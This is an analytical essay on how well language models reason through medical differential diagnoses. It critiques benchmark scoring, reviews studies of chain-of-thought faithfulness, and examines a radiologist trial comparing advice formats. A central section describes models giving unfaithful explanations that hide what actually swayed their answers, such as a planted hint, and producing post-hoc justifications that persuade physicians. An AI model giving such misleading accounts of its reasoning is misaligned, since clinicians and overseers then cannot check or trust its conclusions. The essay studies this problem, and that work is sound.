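The most widely reported study of how good the models' differentials are is *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open* in April. The researchers, most of them at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general-purpose models. The oldest included Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

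The study used 29 vignettes (written patient cases) from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that publishes them as teaching exercises. Each vignette unfolds in steps, with questions for which the reader must select every correct option. The questions cover five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. Each model retained the whole conversation as it moved through a case. It also received the next batch of information whether or not its differential had been right, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham.

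Each model answered the questions for every vignette three times, producing 16,254 responses. That works out to 258 questions, or about nine per vignette. Nine medical students scored the free-text replies against the manual's answer key, with one student scoring each reply.

Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The failure rate, the share of questions a model did not answer fully correctly, was highest for differential diagnosis, where it often exceeded 0.80. It was lowest for final diagnosis, where it was below 0.40 for all models, according to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD.

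### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs). They plot a model's accuracy in the five domains on five axes from a common centre and join the points to form a pentagon. The score is the pentagon's area divided by the area for a perfect model. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64.

The researchers chose an area because they wanted to reward balanced performance. A short calculation suggests that it does this only weakly. Suppose the axes are evenly spaced, and let a₁ to a₅ be the accuracies in the order in which they appear around the plot. Each pair of neighbouring axes encloses a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so the score is

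(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

A model with the same accuracy in all five domains therefore scores the square of that accuracy. At 88 percent everywhere, it would score 0.77. A hypothetical uneven model with accuracies of 0.75 for differential diagnosis, 0.80 for testing, 0.95 for final diagnosis, 0.88 for management and 0.90 for the remaining domain would average 0.856 and score 0.733. An even model with the same average would score the same.

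Most of the drop from "81 to 90 percent accurate" to "0.64 to 0.78" comes from squaring, which would lower a balanced model's score too. Squaring also increases the differences between models, which probably explains much of the "wider separation" that Rao and colleagues cite as an advantage of the score. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The separate results for each domain are more informative about differentials.

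### Why the 80 percent figure needs care

A reply failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a reply with four of five correct conditions counted the same as a reply with none. With partial credit, the models' accuracy on differential questions was about 75 percent, according to the Attia commentary. This is compatible with a failure rate above 80 percent. Suppose a question offers six conditions and a model judges each one correctly 75 percent of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right only 0.75⁶, or 18 percent, of the time, and so fails 82 percent of such questions. The real questions differ in length, and a model's errors on one question are probably related, but the example shows how far apart the two measures can be.

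Strict scoring probably also exaggerates the gap between domains, because a final diagnosis is usually one condition, which leaves fewer ways to get the answer partly wrong. The gap remains under a milder measure, though. The researchers' regression analysis, which estimates how each type of question affects accuracy, put differential questions about 21 percentage points below final-diagnosis questions. The models were therefore weaker at differentials, but the 80 percent failure rate overstates how weak they were.

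The researchers left web search and any optional reasoning setting off because they wanted to assess the base models. Some of the 21 models, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, reason by design. Models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the others. But the others included many of the oldest models, so age may explain part of the difference. The vignettes were also public and may have been in the models' training data, which would make the results too favourable.

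No clinicians answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study for comparisons with humans. This considerably limits what readers can conclude from the headline result, because an experienced doctor might also fail to select exactly the set of conditions in the manual's answer key.

Several accounts omitted these conditions. The press release states that all the models failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80 percent of the time. Marc Succi, the senior researcher, described the failure more exactly as not "getting the full list" in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*. Business Standard's *Relying on AI for health advice?* presented the figure as a misdiagnosis rate, saying that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases." If a patient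 has a clot in the lung, a model that selects pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart attack but misses a collapsed lung fails the question without having misdiagnosed the patient.

### Do models collapse onto single answers?

Rao and colleagues claim that LLMs produce weak differentials because they "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty and keep refining their differentials. If this is right, these models typically fail through premature closure rather than by producing a fragmented differential.

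The reported failure rates cannot show that models settle on one diagnosis too early. A model can fail a select-all question by leaving out a correct condition or by adding a wrong one, and the failure rate combines the two. To support the claim, the researchers would need to report how many options each model selected compared with the answer key, and whether models more often selected too many or too few. Strong results on final diagnosis do not support the claim either, since a model can name the right disease at the end of a case without having settled on it at the start.

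Press accounts of the same study disagree about what the models do wrong. Ion reports that they settle on one conclusion too soon. Business Standard reports that they generate several possibilities but often fail to rank the correct one first. NDTV's *AI Chatbots Mislead In 50% Cases, Struggle With Complex Clinical Diagnosis* says that they both jump to conclusions and fail to prioritise life-threatening conditions. But the failure rates come from select-all questions, which do not require a ranking, so they are no better evidence of poor prioritising than of settling on one conclusion too soon. The data would fit either explanation, or a mixture that varies from model to model.

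Succi goes further and suspects that the architecture of LLMs inherently limits them, because they predict patterns and need a lot of information to do so. The study did not test this belief. Each company's newer models steadily improved on its older ones, which doesn't refute him but gives some reason to wait before calling the limit permanent.

### How new facts change a model's judgement

The script concordance test directly measures how people or models revise a judgement when they receive new evidence. In the format that *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes, the test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, receives one new piece of information, and rates on a scale how it affects the hypothesis. An expert panel's answers serve as the standard.

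For the 48-year-old with chest pain, the hypothesis might be a pulmonary embolism and the new fact a normal oxygen reading. Suppose six of ten experts answer "somewhat less likely", three "no change" and one "much less likely". Under the usual scoring method, the most popular answer earns a full point, "no change" half a point, and "much less likely" a sixth, so the test allows for reasonable disagreement. Some items contain a fact that should change nothing, such as how much coffee the patient drinks.

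Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten LLMs for a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5 percent and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

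The errors are more informative than the scores. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, especially those tuned for reasoning. They also changed their rating of a hypothesis when a new fact should have left it unchanged. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90 percent of the time. A model with this fault might rank a clot much higher or lower because of an irrelevant detail such as coffee.

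PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its steps may make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the team's earlier preprint on four models, GPT-4o beat the reasoning model o1-preview by about five points, which surprised the researchers. But o3, also a reasoning model, later beat GPT-4o. The test also measures agreement with experts, so its scores are only as reliable as the experts' judgment. If a panel tends to avoid the ends of the scale, a test-taker who does the same will gain points without necessarily reasoning better.

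The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may score differently. The result is still relevant to why models give fragmented lists. If models had learned a general reluctance to commit, one would expect too many answers in the middle of the scale, but McCoy and colleagues found too few.

### Newer models, and results that disagree

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment with real emergency patients is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of Rao. They gave o1 and two attending physicians the records available at three points in the care of 76 patients. At triage, when only the main complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note were available, o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the two physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6 percent for o1 and 78.9 and 69.7 percent for the physicians,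 and the difference between o1 and the better physician was no longer statistically significant.

Arya Rao, the lead researcher of the *JAMA Network Open* study, describes models as struggling "at the open-ended start of a case". In the emergency records, however, o1 had its largest lead over doctors at the start. The two findings are compatible because o1 did worse with little information than with a lot, but the doctors lost even more accuracy. The scoring also differed, since o1 needed only to put the right diagnosis first, while Rao's models had to reproduce a whole set of conditions. Brodeur and colleagues also ran their models with high reasoning effort. Even allenlimd, who criticizes the paper's other scores, considers the emergency-records experiment its best, but adds that emergency doctors rarely decide anything on the triage differential alone.

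OncoRounds comes closer to testing Rao's finding on 2026 models with reasoning enabled. Its 32 models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a reasoning version of GPT-5.2, and 23 returned at least part of their reasoning. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent overall. On average, the models scored 66.6 percent for diagnosis, 58.8 percent for treatment and 43.6 percent for what Braitsch and colleagues call differential reasoning. Every model scored lowest on differential reasoning. The average gap of 23 points between diagnosis and differential reasoning is close to the one in Rao's regression.

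The name "differential reasoning" is misleading, though, because the score measures how well a model's alternative diagnoses match the experts' list and doesn't count the reasons for them. Braitsch and colleagues graded the reasoning text separately for the 17 models that returned all of it. The text averaged 8.2 out of 10 and earned 89 percent of the points for differential diagnosis. Those marks may be generous, because the grader was Claude Opus 4.6 and two other Claude models were among the top three. The researchers also warn that differentials are the most subjective part of their test. The test had only 20 cases, all complex and all from one specialty, so the size of the gap may be different for other patients, such as one with chest pain.

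The same reasoning texts offer some evidence on whether models settle on a diagnosis too early or list too many. The graders looked for named errors and found them in 8.8 percent of the evaluations. The most common were premature closure, anchoring (holding on to a first impression) and search satisficing (stopping the search after one plausible explanation). Overly broad lists without any ranking, which are close to a fragmented differential, had their own category but were not among the most common errors. This gives Rao and colleagues' claim some support, but the errors were infrequent, and the graders looked at the models' working, not at what a chatbot would show a patient.

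The models in *KlinikeBench* are newer still. Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7 percent of its tasks but met every requirement, including the essential questions and necessary clinical actions, in only 29.4 percent. The second figure was the highest among the 31 models, which averaged 13.4 percent. This all-or-nothing scoring requires the same caution as in Rao's study. Much of the shortfall seems to come from actions, since the models completed only 27.9 percent of the required ones on average. The main results do not include a grade for the differential, so it is unclear from them whether it remains the weak point. They do show that a 2026 model can reach the correct diagnosis without doing the work needed to justify it.

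### Grading the differential itself

Some newer tests try to grade the quality of a differential instead of checking it for one correct diagnosis. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), a model gives four alternative diagnoses, and the grader compares them with those a competent eye specialist would consider. A differential that omits a "must-not-miss" diagnosis cannot count as complete, but four diagnoses listed without explanation could still earn the top grade. The grading prompt in *ClinicalMC* (2026) also covers whether the supporting evidence is sufficient, relevant and accurate. However, the diagnoses and evidence share a single mark, from 0 to 100 in steps of 25, so a low mark does not show which was at fault.

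*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to the standard of a reasoned conclusion. Graders score differentials from 1 to 5 using only the evidence available at that point in the case. They do not mark down a sound differential merely because the eventual diagnosis was not ranked first. A reply that misses a critical diagnosis or a dangerous mimic despite the available evidence scores 1, and one that includes a relevant diagnosis but ranks the conditions badly scores 2. A plausible differential with incomplete ranking or incomplete support from the findings scores 3.

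The bare list for the 48-year-old would probably score 2 on this scale because it starts with muscle strain, or 1 if the grader thinks the history should have suggested aortic dissection as a mimic. Moving pulmonary embolism to the top might raise the score to 3, but a higher score would require reasons drawn from the patient's findings.

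## Whether the reasoning a model shows is complete and true to its answer

Reasons drawn from a patient's findings earn marks on such a rubric, but they can still mislead. Displayed reasoning is complete if no step is missing between the findings and the conclusion, and valid if each step follows from the ones before it. A doctor who knows the case can judge both by reading the text, but cannot tell whether the reasoning is also faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached another way.

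An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the 48-year-old with sudden chest pain mentions lifting a heavy suitcase and adds that a brother, who is a nurse, suspects a pulled muscle. Suppose the assistant then puts muscle strain first because of the brother's opinion.

The assistant might explain: "The pain is sharp and gets worse with a deep breath. Pain like that always comes from the chest wall. You strained yours lifting a suitcase, and you feel breathless because deep breaths hurt." This explanation is complete because no step is missing between the findings and the diagnosis. It is invalid because a clot or pneumonia can irritate the lining of the lung and cause the same pain. It is also unfaithful because it leaves out the brother.

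A valid explanation might read, "Lifting a suitcase can strain a chest muscle, and a strained chest muscle hurts on a deep breath. A strain could therefore explain your pain." Each step follows, but the explanation gives no reason for ranking a strain first on the list. It also leaves out the breathlessness, the flight and the brother.

The faithful explanation, "Muscle strain comes first because your brother suspects it," is the least impressive. It states exactly what changed the answer, but a relative's guess is weak evidence, and the explanation cites no clinical findings.

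### What users see of the reasoning

If an assistant shows only its final answer, the user sees only the explanation included in that answer. A summary of the chain of thought can omit a faulty step, which makes the argument look better than it was, or omit a sound step, which leaves a gap that the original did not have. Even the full chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

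Developers differ in how much they disclose about their models' reasoning. Nine of the 32 models in Braitsch and colleagues' blood cancer test returned none of their reasoning. Last winter, ChatGPT subscribers could choose between GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast mode, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which generates more intermediate steps. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* that OpenAI did not disclose ChatGPT's standing instructions or how many tokens each mode spends on reasoning.

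Diyasena and colleagues tested the model's Instant and Thinking modes on 193 sample questions from a British examination for doctors training in internal medicine, asking each question three times in each mode. Instant answered 94.8 percent correctly and Thinking 97.2 percent. When asked to pick the best of five options, the model chose a single answer and explained it in all 1,158 replies.

Two reviewers then looked for where the explanation in each of the 46 wrong replies first departed from the official rationale. Instant's errors were concentrated in misreadings of the question and a preference for familiar diagnoses. Thinking's errors were more varied, and a larger share of them were flawed or incomplete chains of reasoning. In the sample case for that category, the model recognises the need for urgent surgery on a twisted testicle but then recommends an ultrasound first. Thinking made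 only 16 errors, so its share of each error type is imprecise. The reviewers also examined only wrong answers, so they could not find bad reasoning behind right ones.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The brother's remark resembles a planted hint, which is a common way to test faithfulness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested closed-source models on medical questions with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." The hint was right in one condition and wrong in another. The researchers compared replies to the same questions with and without a hint, and recorded accuracy, how often the answer changed, how often the model chose the hinted option and how often the explanation mentioned the hint.

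None of these measures is enough on its own. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without hints and then with wrong hints. It chooses the hinted option in four cases before seeing any hint and in 32 afterwards, so the hint can explain at most the 28 additional cases. If ten explanations mention the hint, the model may have mentioned it in all ten in order to reject it, so those mentions don't establish even partial honesty. Judging honesty requires counting how many of the 28 explanations mention the hint.

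*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses only cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer but argues, against the usual reading of the result, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the brother's remark might lead a model to look for signs of a strain, and the model might then base its answer on the suitcase. An explanation that cites only the suitcase omits a cause without inventing one. The distinction seems right, but it would not reassure a doctor much, since the remark would still have influenced the diagnosis without the doctor seeing it. The paper's experiments used general questions, not medical ones.

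Researchers can also test an explanation by deleting a finding from the case and checking whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) does this with clinical questions. If an explanation cites the patient's flight but the model gives the same answer without it, the flight may not have affected the answer. The study concludes that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading signs of faithfulness. A model can be right, and give much the same explanation every time, while citing concepts that do not determine its answer.

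However, a yes-or-no test of this kind can miss real influence. Suppose deleting the flight lowers a model's probability of a clot from 20 to 14 percent, but a clot still ranks first. The flight would count as irrelevant because the answer did not change, even though deleting it cut the probability by nearly a third. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* presents its measure as a test of how sensitive the answer is to the text, not as a view of the model's internal workings.

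Another test removes steps from the reasoning itself. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study of medical questions in which Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one step at a time. They counted a step as causal only if removing it changed the model's prediction. The review calls this the closest existing approach to closing the gap in clinical grading, but notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the step, because it may be able to work out the missing step from the others.

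The same review cites two results from outside medicine. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features a model never mentions in its explanation can steer its answer. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models justified answers after the fact even on realistic prompts with no planted bias, at rates that varied widely between commercial models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, which cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A rate measured on general-knowledge questions therefore can't be assumed to apply to an assistant that answers questions about chest pain.

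Developers may be able to use such tests to improve models as well as measure them. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning, checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies, and training the model so that its reasoning and answers agree. For the 48-year-old, if the flight was presented as decisive, the answer should change when the flight is removed from the case.

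### How the AI Consilium benchmark grades coherence

Doctors who grade clinical reasoning usually grade only the text. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes the R-IDEA scale, which awards up to ten points for the summary of the case, the differential, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the justification of the alternatives. Educators designed such scales for students and doctors. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* observes that they were not designed to detect unfaithful explanations.

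In *AI Consilium* (October 2026), Bokov, Panin and colleagues grade the coherence of the reasoning separately from the quality of the conclusion, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Score | Coherence of the reasoning | Final conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conclusions contradict the data, do not follow from them or rest on invented facts | Missing, wrong, contradictory or resting on invented facts |
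| 1 | Fragments of logic, with important conclusions unexplained | Too general, incomplete, or a repeated list of diagnoses with no clear position |
| 2 | Mostly coherent, with a few gaps or an incomplete timeline | Mostly right, but unclear about probability, limits or links to the data |
| 3 | A clear chain from the data through the differential to the conclusion and plan | A specific, justified diagnosis or working hypothesis, with a level of confidence and the data that could change it |

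The top score for a conclusion closely matches a reasoned conclusion, and a score of 1 covers a fragmented differential. The coherence scale measures completeness and validity together, so gaps and bad inferences both lower the score. Under a further rule, a fluent argument cannot make up for a false premise. If a report invents a blood result and bases its diagnosis on it, the report scores 0 for factual accuracy and at most 1 on the criteria that depend on the invented result.

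Bokov and colleagues tested eight models on 190 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model played the roles of up to five specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then reviewed a joint report. The models worked on a free-form and a structured version of each case, producing 3,040 final reports. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the eight models, also graded the reports, after the researchers had tuned its instructions against six physicians' ratings of other cases.

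The reports received the top score 90.4 percent of the time for coherence and 80.9 percent for the differential. But 62.8 percent of the scored conclusions got 0 or 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, averaged almost 3 for coherence but only about 1.7 for its conclusions. The researchers infer that models now need to improve most at forming a conclusion, since they already produce plausible differentials.

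Two weaknesses in the conclusion score limit how strongly that result supports the idea that models reason well and then fail to conclude. First, the score depends partly on agreement with the published diagnosis, so a report that clearly commits to the wrong disease can score 0. The 62.8 percent therefore includes wrong conclusions as well as missing ones. Second, the grader's conclusion scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points in the validation cases. On the scale of 0 to 3, giving every report 1.5 would produce an error of at most 1.5 points, although this comparison is rough because the published error apparently includes penalties for missing scores. The average error for coherence was 0.89, which is still large on this scale.

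The coherence scores also do not measure faithfulness. The models received each case's title and publication identifier before writing their first opinions, and Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate memory from fresh reasoning. A model that recognised a case could have recalled the diagnosis, written a coherent argument for it from the findings, and received full marks for coherence.

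Asking for structured reasoning made little difference to the argument itself. The structured version required separate fields for the findings, the differential with reasons, the plan and the final opinion. Average coherence was 2.82 in both versions, and conclusions scored slightly lower in the structured one, but plan scores rose from 2.44 to 2.74. The structured instructions were also more detailed, so the format alone may not explain the improvement.

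### What physicians thought of the reasoning

In *Do I Trust the AI?* (January 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-V3, and eight physicians on nine cases. The models and physicians questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis, their reasoning and a treatment plan. The researchers put the results into a uniform style, and 37 other physicians ranked them and scored them on seven qualities.

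Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 often took the top two places, just ahead of senior specialists, while doctors working outside their specialty came last. Physicians still criticised how the models reached their answers. One noted that a model suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. In a rare neurological case that most participants got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support it. Another physician objected to a plan to give large volumes of fluid to a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, because the patient's weak heart could not cope with them.

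Xu and colleagues attribute much of the physicians' distrust to this missing search for evidence. Their analysis of the rankings fits that interpretation. An analysis's rank depended most on whether it seemed acceptable in real practice, then on the logic of the questions to the patient, and less on the accuracy of the diagnosis or the soundness of the reasoning.

Those last two scores were strongly correlated (0.76). Good reasoning may produce more correct diagnoses, but the physicians could also see the reference answers, and an argument can look sounder to someone who knows its conclusion is correct. The physicians judged only the reasoning the models displayed, so they could criticize its completeness and validity but could not tell from an incoherent Gemini explanation how the model had found the diagnosis.

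### Whether an unfaithful explanation is still useful

The usual argument for showing reasoning is that it lets a clinician check the answer, as the fuller of the two replies to the invented patient does. A doctor who receives only "pulmonary embolism" has to work through the whole case to know whether to agree.

The objection is that an unfaithful explanation persuades the doctor without showing how the model reached its answer. If the brother's remark produced "muscle strain", a polished paragraph about chest muscles makes the answer more convincing but no better supported. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, although the explanations contained a substantial number of errors. This result concerns physicians' agreement rather than their accuracy, which other trials have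 measured, but it shows that an unreliable explanation can still persuade physicians.

Defenders of explanations can reply that a doctor can check an explanation's claims against the patient's record whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. The doctor can confirm the flight, examine the legs and decide whether the findings support a clot, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

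This reply is right about false claims and bad inferences, but a diagnosis, unlike a valid proof, can be overturned by a single omitted finding. An explanation for muscle strain could accurately mention the suitcase, the sharp pain and the absence of leg swelling. A doctor who checked only those three claims would find nothing wrong and might send home a patient with a clot. To catch the error, the doctor has to notice that the explanation leaves out the breathlessness and the flight.

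The reply therefore works best when it explains the evidence against the leading diagnosis and which findings would change that diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats the second part as a separate test, in which a clinical model must identify a realistic change in the facts that would make another answer more appropriate. For the 48-year-old, a CT scan that shows no clot would be such a change. If a model would change its diagnosis only after an implausible change to the case, its explanation may have little clinical use.

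Software might help with part of the check by measuring how well a diagnosis fits the record, without relying on the explanation. Hirosawa and colleagues tried this on lists that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023 for 392 case reports. A separate small model calculated how predictable each diagnosis was from the text of the case. A correct diagnosis scored better than a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, but it did not reliably score better than the strongest wrong diagnosis in the same list. Doctors usually need help with that second comparison, so the method cannot yet replace reading the record.

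Faithfulness matters more when someone has to decide how far to trust an assistant with future patients. A doctor who checks one explanation carefully may protect that patient even if the explanation is unfaithful. But a hospital that wants an assistant to sort referrals needs to know whether a referring doctor's guess sways its answers. Explanations that omit the guess will not reveal this, so the hospital would have to test the assistant on the same cases with and without the guess.

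## What clinicians do with a list, a single answer or an explanation

The effect of an assistant's reply on a patient depends on how the doctor uses it. One doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis that another rejects, and the doctor who rejects it may still not find the right one. Several trials have measured how often doctors follow wrong advice, and one directly compared a single answer, a list and a step-by-step explanation.

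### A trial of three formats

Spitzer and colleagues ran that comparison online in late November 2025 with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of picture quizzes. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is normally multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnoses, with no time limit.

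The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without an LLM. The other three received advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, each in a different format. The single answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list ranked five diagnoses and briefly justified each. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

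| | Single answer | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Model's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no LLM, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
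| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

Only the gain with chain of thought was statistically significant. Radiologists who read a chain of thought scored 7.2 points higher than those who got a single answer and 9.7 points higher than those who got a list. The pattern was similar among specialists working on cases from their own field, whose accuracy improved by 13.0 points with chain of thought and 3.7 points with the list.

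The radiologists seem not to have noticed the difference, since the three groups rated their advice as about equally helpful. A hospital that asked its doctors which format they liked would probably learn little about which one made them more accurate. Similarly, in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with second-year medical students, the students could not reliably tell when a chatbot had helped their reasoning and when it had harmed it.

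### When the model was wrong

The trial counted a radiologist as adhering to the model's advice if both gave the same diagnosis, and as overriding it if they differed. For lists of five diagnoses, only the first counted. When that first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63.3 percent of cases if its explanation was correct, and in 80.0 percent if the explanation was also wrong. A correct explanation can still support a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists shown a single answer or a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses less than half as often.

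GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 13 of the 20 cases, ranked it second in three, and omitted it in the other four. The result for the list is surprising because clinicians who weighed the listed diagnoses as alternatives should have found the correct one fairly easily in the three cases where it came second.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Step-by-step reasoning may let a radiologist see where an argument fails, and a list of five diagnoses may narrow the search to those five, much as the pruned fault trees did for people judging why a car would not start.

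The suggestion about checking the argument fits poorly with another of their results. In the chain-of-thought group, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 90.8 percent of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0 percent of the time when it was incorrect. If they had been checking the steps, faulty ones should have made them more doubtful. The researchers conclude that the correctness of the explanation had little influence on adherence. Perhaps the radiologists judged the diagnosis against the scan and only skimmed the argument, or perhaps the mistakes in the explanations were too minor to matter. The trial shows that radiologists with a chain of thought made better decisions, but it gives little evidence that they did so by checking the reasoning.

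Radiologists who overrode a wrong diagnosis also did not always find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. With chain of thought, the model was right in 16 of 20 cases, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses at least 90.8 percent of the time, which gives them at least 14.5 correct answers on average. Because they scored below the model's 16, they can have averaged at most about 1.5 correct answers in the other four cases, or 37 percent. Yet they rejected the model's diagnosis in about 70 percent of those cases, so many of them must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

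An earlier trial found that doctors with an LLM can do worse than the LLM alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use an LLM had a median score of 76 percent and those with only conventional resources 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the LLM could ask it whatever they liked, so the trial cannot show whether they failed to benefit more because of the form of the replies, the questions they asked or their reluctance to believe the answers.

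### How much of the difference comes from the format

The chain-of-thought group had better advice as well as a different format. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 16 cases with chain of thought and in 13 with the list. By a rough calculation, this difference could account for most of the observed 9.7-point gap between the two groups' average scores. Each case is worth five percentage points of a radiologist's score. If 90 percent of radiologists answer correctly when the model's first diagnosis is right and 30 percent when it is wrong, whatever the format, then three more correct diagnoses raise the average score by 3 × 5 × 0.6, or 9 points.

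Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by keeping only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. In these cases, radiologists with the list were right 95.83 percent of the time and those with chain of thought 94.02 percent, so the two groups were about equally accurate. Radiologists with a single answer were right 89.58 percent of the time, and those without an LLM 77.60 percent.

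This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that lists are a poor format, but it is limited. The percentages would fit a subset of only eight cases (or, less plausibly, 16), and scores as high as 95 percent suggest that the model was right in most or all of them. The comparison therefore indicates that a list with short justifications helps as much as a chain of thought when both are right. It provides very little evidence about what happens when both are wrong, which is when the list looked dangerous. The researchers also point out that the restriction removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

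They also kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In that analysis, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with a single answer, and about 2.8 times as high as with a list. But this adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses as equally misleading, when some are much more tempting than others and the three formats went wrong on partly different cases.

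The small number of cases makes that a serious problem. The model was wrong in five cases with the single answer, seven with the list (counting only the first item) and four with chain of thought. The researchers then split these by whether the explanation was correct, so the 80.0 percent figure rests on at most six cases. The single-answer figures fit a split of two cases and three. One case with an unusually convincing wrong answer could change any of these percentages substantially, and recruiting more radiologists would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same 20 patients.

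Other adjustments make the headline result less clear. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar traits, the researchers report an advantage of only 3.9 points for chain of thought over the list, which was not significant. That passage of the paper may contain an error, since it gives identical figures for two different comparisons. Another analysis adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers, and put the list group 4.8 points below the radiologists who had no LLM. This is hard to interpret because the format largely determined the length of the advice, and the control group had no advice to measure.

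Attrition may also have biased the results. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. If impatient radiologists were more likely to quit with one format than another, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the number of diagnoses from the effect of the depth of reasoning, because the list offered five diagnoses with a little reasoning about each, while the chain of thought offered one diagnosis with a lot of reasoning. No group received a bare list of names or a reasoned conclusion. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4's chains of thought helped these radiologists more than its lists did, but much weaker evidence that the list format itself makes doctors too trusting.

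### A list that changes during the consultation

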